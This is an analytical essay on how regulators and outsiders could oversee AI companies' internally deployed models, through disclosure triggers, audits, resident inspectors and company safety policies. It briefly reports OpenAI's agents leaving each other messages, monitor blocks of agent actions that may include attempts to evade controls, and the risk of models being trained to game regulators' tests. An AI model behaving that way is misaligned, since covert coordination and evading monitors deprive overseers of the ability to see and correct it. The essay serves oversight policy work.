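Even a regulator who knows about a model may have outdated information about it. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so companies release models in versions. Internal models don't need that stability. Engineers can retrain one on the company's code, connect it to other agents and copy it into several variants that develop separately.

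California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, but let each company decide which changes to a model are large enough to disclose sooner. Suppose a company assesses a model at the start of January and promises an early update if any change improves its score on a test of unsupervised work by 10%. On each of the next 60 working days, engineers make an adjustment that raises the score by 1%. No adjustment comes near the threshold, so the company sends nothing until its next summary. By then the score has risen to

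1.01<sup>60</sup> ≈ 1.82

times its January level, an improvement of 82%. During the same weeks, staff may have let the model edit training code, start other agents and work overnight without a reviewer. Each decision could look minor to the person making it.

Much of the problem comes from comparing each version with the previous day's. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it had reported, the improvement would pass 10% on the tenth working day, and the regulator would receive about six updates in the quarter. This fix would be easy to make, but it would miss changes that the test doesn't measure. Kwon and Casper suggest further triggers for a new assessment, such as a demonstrated ability to deceive, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of worrying incidents. More triggers would mean more paperwork, and companies might train models to do well on the tests that matter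 to regulators.

### What each kind of oversight would show

Several measures could give outsiders a better view, though none of them would be enough alone.

| Measure | What outsiders learn | Who can check it | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies build frontier models | Officials with evidence from suppliers or investors | Little beyond a form | Reveals no models; a secretive company may not register |
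| Notice before major internal use | That a model is about to start work, and with what permissions | Officials, if they have the staff | Delay, if the company must wait for consent | Use may grow without a clear beginning |
| Disclosure of AI research automation | How much research AI does, and how much of it people review | Auditors with access to computing records | Constant record-keeping | Companies may put work in misleading categories |
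| Incident reports | What has gone wrong | Investigators, after the event | Small until something happens | Staff may miss an incident or not recognise it |
| Protected whistleblowing | What managers conceal | The authority that receives the report | Investigating mistaken reports | Too few employees may know enough |
| Independent audits | Whether precautions exist and work | The auditor, under government supervision | Fees and staff time | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit |
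| Resident inspectors | What happens from day to day | The inspectors themselves | Scarce experts and extra security | Inspectors may grow too close to the company |

Stix and colleagues recommend a version of advance notice. A company would write a system card describing a model's capabilities, evaluations and safety measures before using the model internally. It would share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Inside the company, a dedicated team and a board would supervise internal deployment, and a usage policy would set out who may use the model and under what conditions. Stix and colleagues also want companies and governments to prepare joint emergency plans, and they suggest that governments could offer companies help with energy and security in return for transparency.

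It is hard to decide when the notice is due, because a model can move gradually from experiment to everyday use. The best solution may be to tie notice to permissions. Someone has to grant a model access to training code or to the open internet, and that decision can leave a dated record. A law could therefore require notice before a company grants certain permissions to a model above a certain level of capability, without having to define "deployment".

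Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes adapting the reports that publicly traded American companies send to financial regulators to cover AI research automation. Developers would file figures every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The figures would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examined. Developers would also report whether people can and do step in before a model's work enters the wider research process, and whether those people have enough time and information to judge it. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. In October the group followed this with a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to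 disclose how they use AI*).

The August blueprint treats companies' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI has replaced, only as a supplement to figures an auditor can check. This is sensible because the same estimate can support very different conclusions. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. The company concluded that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain, which put it far from the danger point. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough, which would mean Anthropic had nearly reached that point.

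More concrete numbers can also be difficult to interpret. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any moment in August. Its monitors checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000 actions in a month. These might have been mostly typing errors or mostly attempts to evade controls, and an outsider would need to read a sample to find out. The company acknowledges that the line between AI assisting with research and AI leading it is partly subjective, and that comparisons between laboratories need common methods and outside verification.

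Computing records could give outsiders some of the verification they need. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, including its purpose, the user, the model and the chip hours it consumed. They warn that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, for example by mislabelling work on new capabilities. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to detect a large shift of computing power into automated research, but an important experiment might be small enough to go undetected.

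Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal things that regular filings leave out, but Kwon and Casper note their limits. Someone who knows only about accidents doesn't know what normal work looks like, so they can't tell when it starts to go wrong. A potential whistleblower has to notice a problem, understand its legal significance and accept a risk to their career. Better legal protection would reduce that risk, and Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate in September to pass the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Whistleblowing is also in some tension with the limits on access that Stix and colleagues recommend. Restricting a model to 20 people, for example, makes it harder to steal or misuse but leaves only those 20 able to report what it does.

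The audits that Illinois will require mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that examiners also judge whether the framework is good enough, and would never delegate that judgment to a private firm. Because no healthy market in AI auditing exists, government examiners would do all the work at first. Private auditors could join later, with safeguards to keep them from depending on their clients. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator controls, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate. Private auditors would lose any early protection from liability once the system relied on them.

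Resident inspectors are the best way to oversee a model that changes every day. The blueprint proposes a standing team to supervise each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest American banks. An inspector working in the building might have noticed in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were leaving each other messages. But some of OpenAI's own staff did notice, and the tests still went ahead, so inspectors also need to be able to call someone who can stop the work. Under the blueprint, senior federal officials could halt development or internal use in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

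Kwon and Casper propose other penalties, all of which depend on someone discovering the violation. They include fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until a company shows that its internal use complies.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models it has already reported on. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always meets this threshold. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis of any model that meets the threshold within 30 days.

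The 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model is riskier, not when staff start using it. If the company took two months to decide, the public could wait three months for the analysis without the company breaching the policy.

Experts within Anthropic draft the risk reports, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the reports are adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small. Anthropic publishes the reports with redactions, acknowledges each redaction and tries to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so critics inside the company have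 a fair chance of spotting a misleading redaction.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The trust also gained the power to request a review in April, according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete report and may publish their criticisms, as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

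OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made less specific promises. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A staff group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Words such as "significant" and "large-scale" leave both companies about as much freedom as "extensively" does in the state laws.

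Companies can also change these policies. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that approach with one that separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their safety commitments. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary policies. The company itself thinks third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

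In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment with the White House that includes independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is "morally binding" but carries no penalty, so its value depends on whether the audits happen and who gets to read them.

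### Oversight by invitation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents, and METR's assessment at Anthropic, show that outsiders can examine a secret system. At Anthropic, METR saw even the test scores of unreleased models, according to Globaia. This makes it hard to argue that such work is too technical or too sensitive for any outsider.

However, both inquiries depended on the company's consent, and that affected what the public learned. OpenAI chose the week the investigators concentrated on, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions affect METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because readers would need to examine that finding to judge whether the acceleration will continue. A developer can also avoid this kind of inquiry altogether by not inviting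 investigators.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has to let outside reviewers in. Under its policy, one of the conditions that make review compulsory is crossing a threshold for automated research, which is met if AI plausibly accounts for a doubling in the pace of progress. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes METR's report on Anthropic to show that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Either reading is defensible, because METR's central estimate was just short of a doubling, with a wide margin of error.

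Anthropic plans to go further by hosting evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also committed to independent evaluators. These evaluators would resemble resident inspectors, except that a company could end or narrow the arrangement if their findings became embarrassing. A law could keep the useful parts of this arrangement but let a regulator choose the evaluators, set the period they examine and decide disputes about redactions.

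### The case against compulsory oversight

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards the White House agreement as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves some questions unanswered. A voluntary standard has advantages because companies understand their own systems and can rewrite a commitment in weeks when the technology changes, while a legislature might take years. In reply, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for binding standards and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. A law need not be as slow as critics fear, because it can leave technical details to a regulator, as the August blueprint does. Binding rules are also easier to justify for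 internal models than for products, because customers can abandon a bad product.

An AI company's most valuable information concerns how it trains its models, and a rival could save years of work by reading it. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping this information secret, but answer that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies have long given regulators confidential information, and that AI regulators could use similar protections. Inspectors could also read the most sensitive records on the company's premises.

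But confidentiality can leave the public as ignorant as before. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security. If a government keeps even its rules secret, citizens can't judge whether it enforces them. The blueprint's public summaries and an annual report of combined figures are a fair compromise. They would show a trend across the industry, though with so few developers even combined figures might expose one company's secrets.

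Reporting could also make theft easier. A government archive describing every developer's strongest models and weakest defences would attract foreign spies, and each resident inspector is one more person they could bribe or deceive. Officials can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by collecting measurements instead of model weights or training recipes and by leaving detailed records with the company. However, Kwon and Casper argue that competition discourages companies from adopting strong security, because isolated computers and strict access controls slow the work down. An inspector who made a company improve its defences might therefore reduce the risk of theft overall.

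Safety researchers worry that the research regulators most want could fall further behind if they had to wait for permission each time they ran a new model or trained a deliberately flawed one. General delays would mostly affect other work. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety research, or about 12% if only AI-driven research counts, according to 吕's report. But some safety experiments would still be delayed, so carefully chosen thresholds would address the worry better. A flawed model on an isolated machine could require only a log entry. A highly capable one with internet access could require advance notice, and only the most dangerous combinations of model and access would require consent. Some harmless experiments would still be misclassified.

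The shortage of expertise is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal proposal from OpenAI and finds that most of what the proposal needs to work does not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to assess the companies. People who can examine a frontier model can usually earn far more by building one. A weak regulator could approve a dangerous system and give everyone false confidence in it.

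Supporters of oversight can reply that only a handful of companies would need examiners at first, and that a small group from METR and Redwood has already done useful work. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving the government dedicated funding and hiring authority for examiners. Waiting for expertise to develop is unlikely to work, because much of the evidence officials would have to learn from is inside the companies. But these points make a stronger case for starting with disclosure and inspection, which are useful even while officials are learning, than for making every company wait for official approval.

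Finally, a company might move the work abroad. This threat is more serious for internal use than for products, because a developer that wants European or American customers has to accept the rules of those markets, while a model with no customers can run wherever there are chips and electricity.

Large computing centres are slow to build, and researchers may not want to emigrate, so few companies could leave quickly. Governments could also refuse to let a company sell any model in their markets until it had shown that its internal use was safe, wherever that use took place. This would have little effect on a developer that sold nothing. Governments would have to cooperate to reach such a company, and they have barely begun to do so. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States had proposed a system for it and China to notify each other about AI incidents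 that affect national security.
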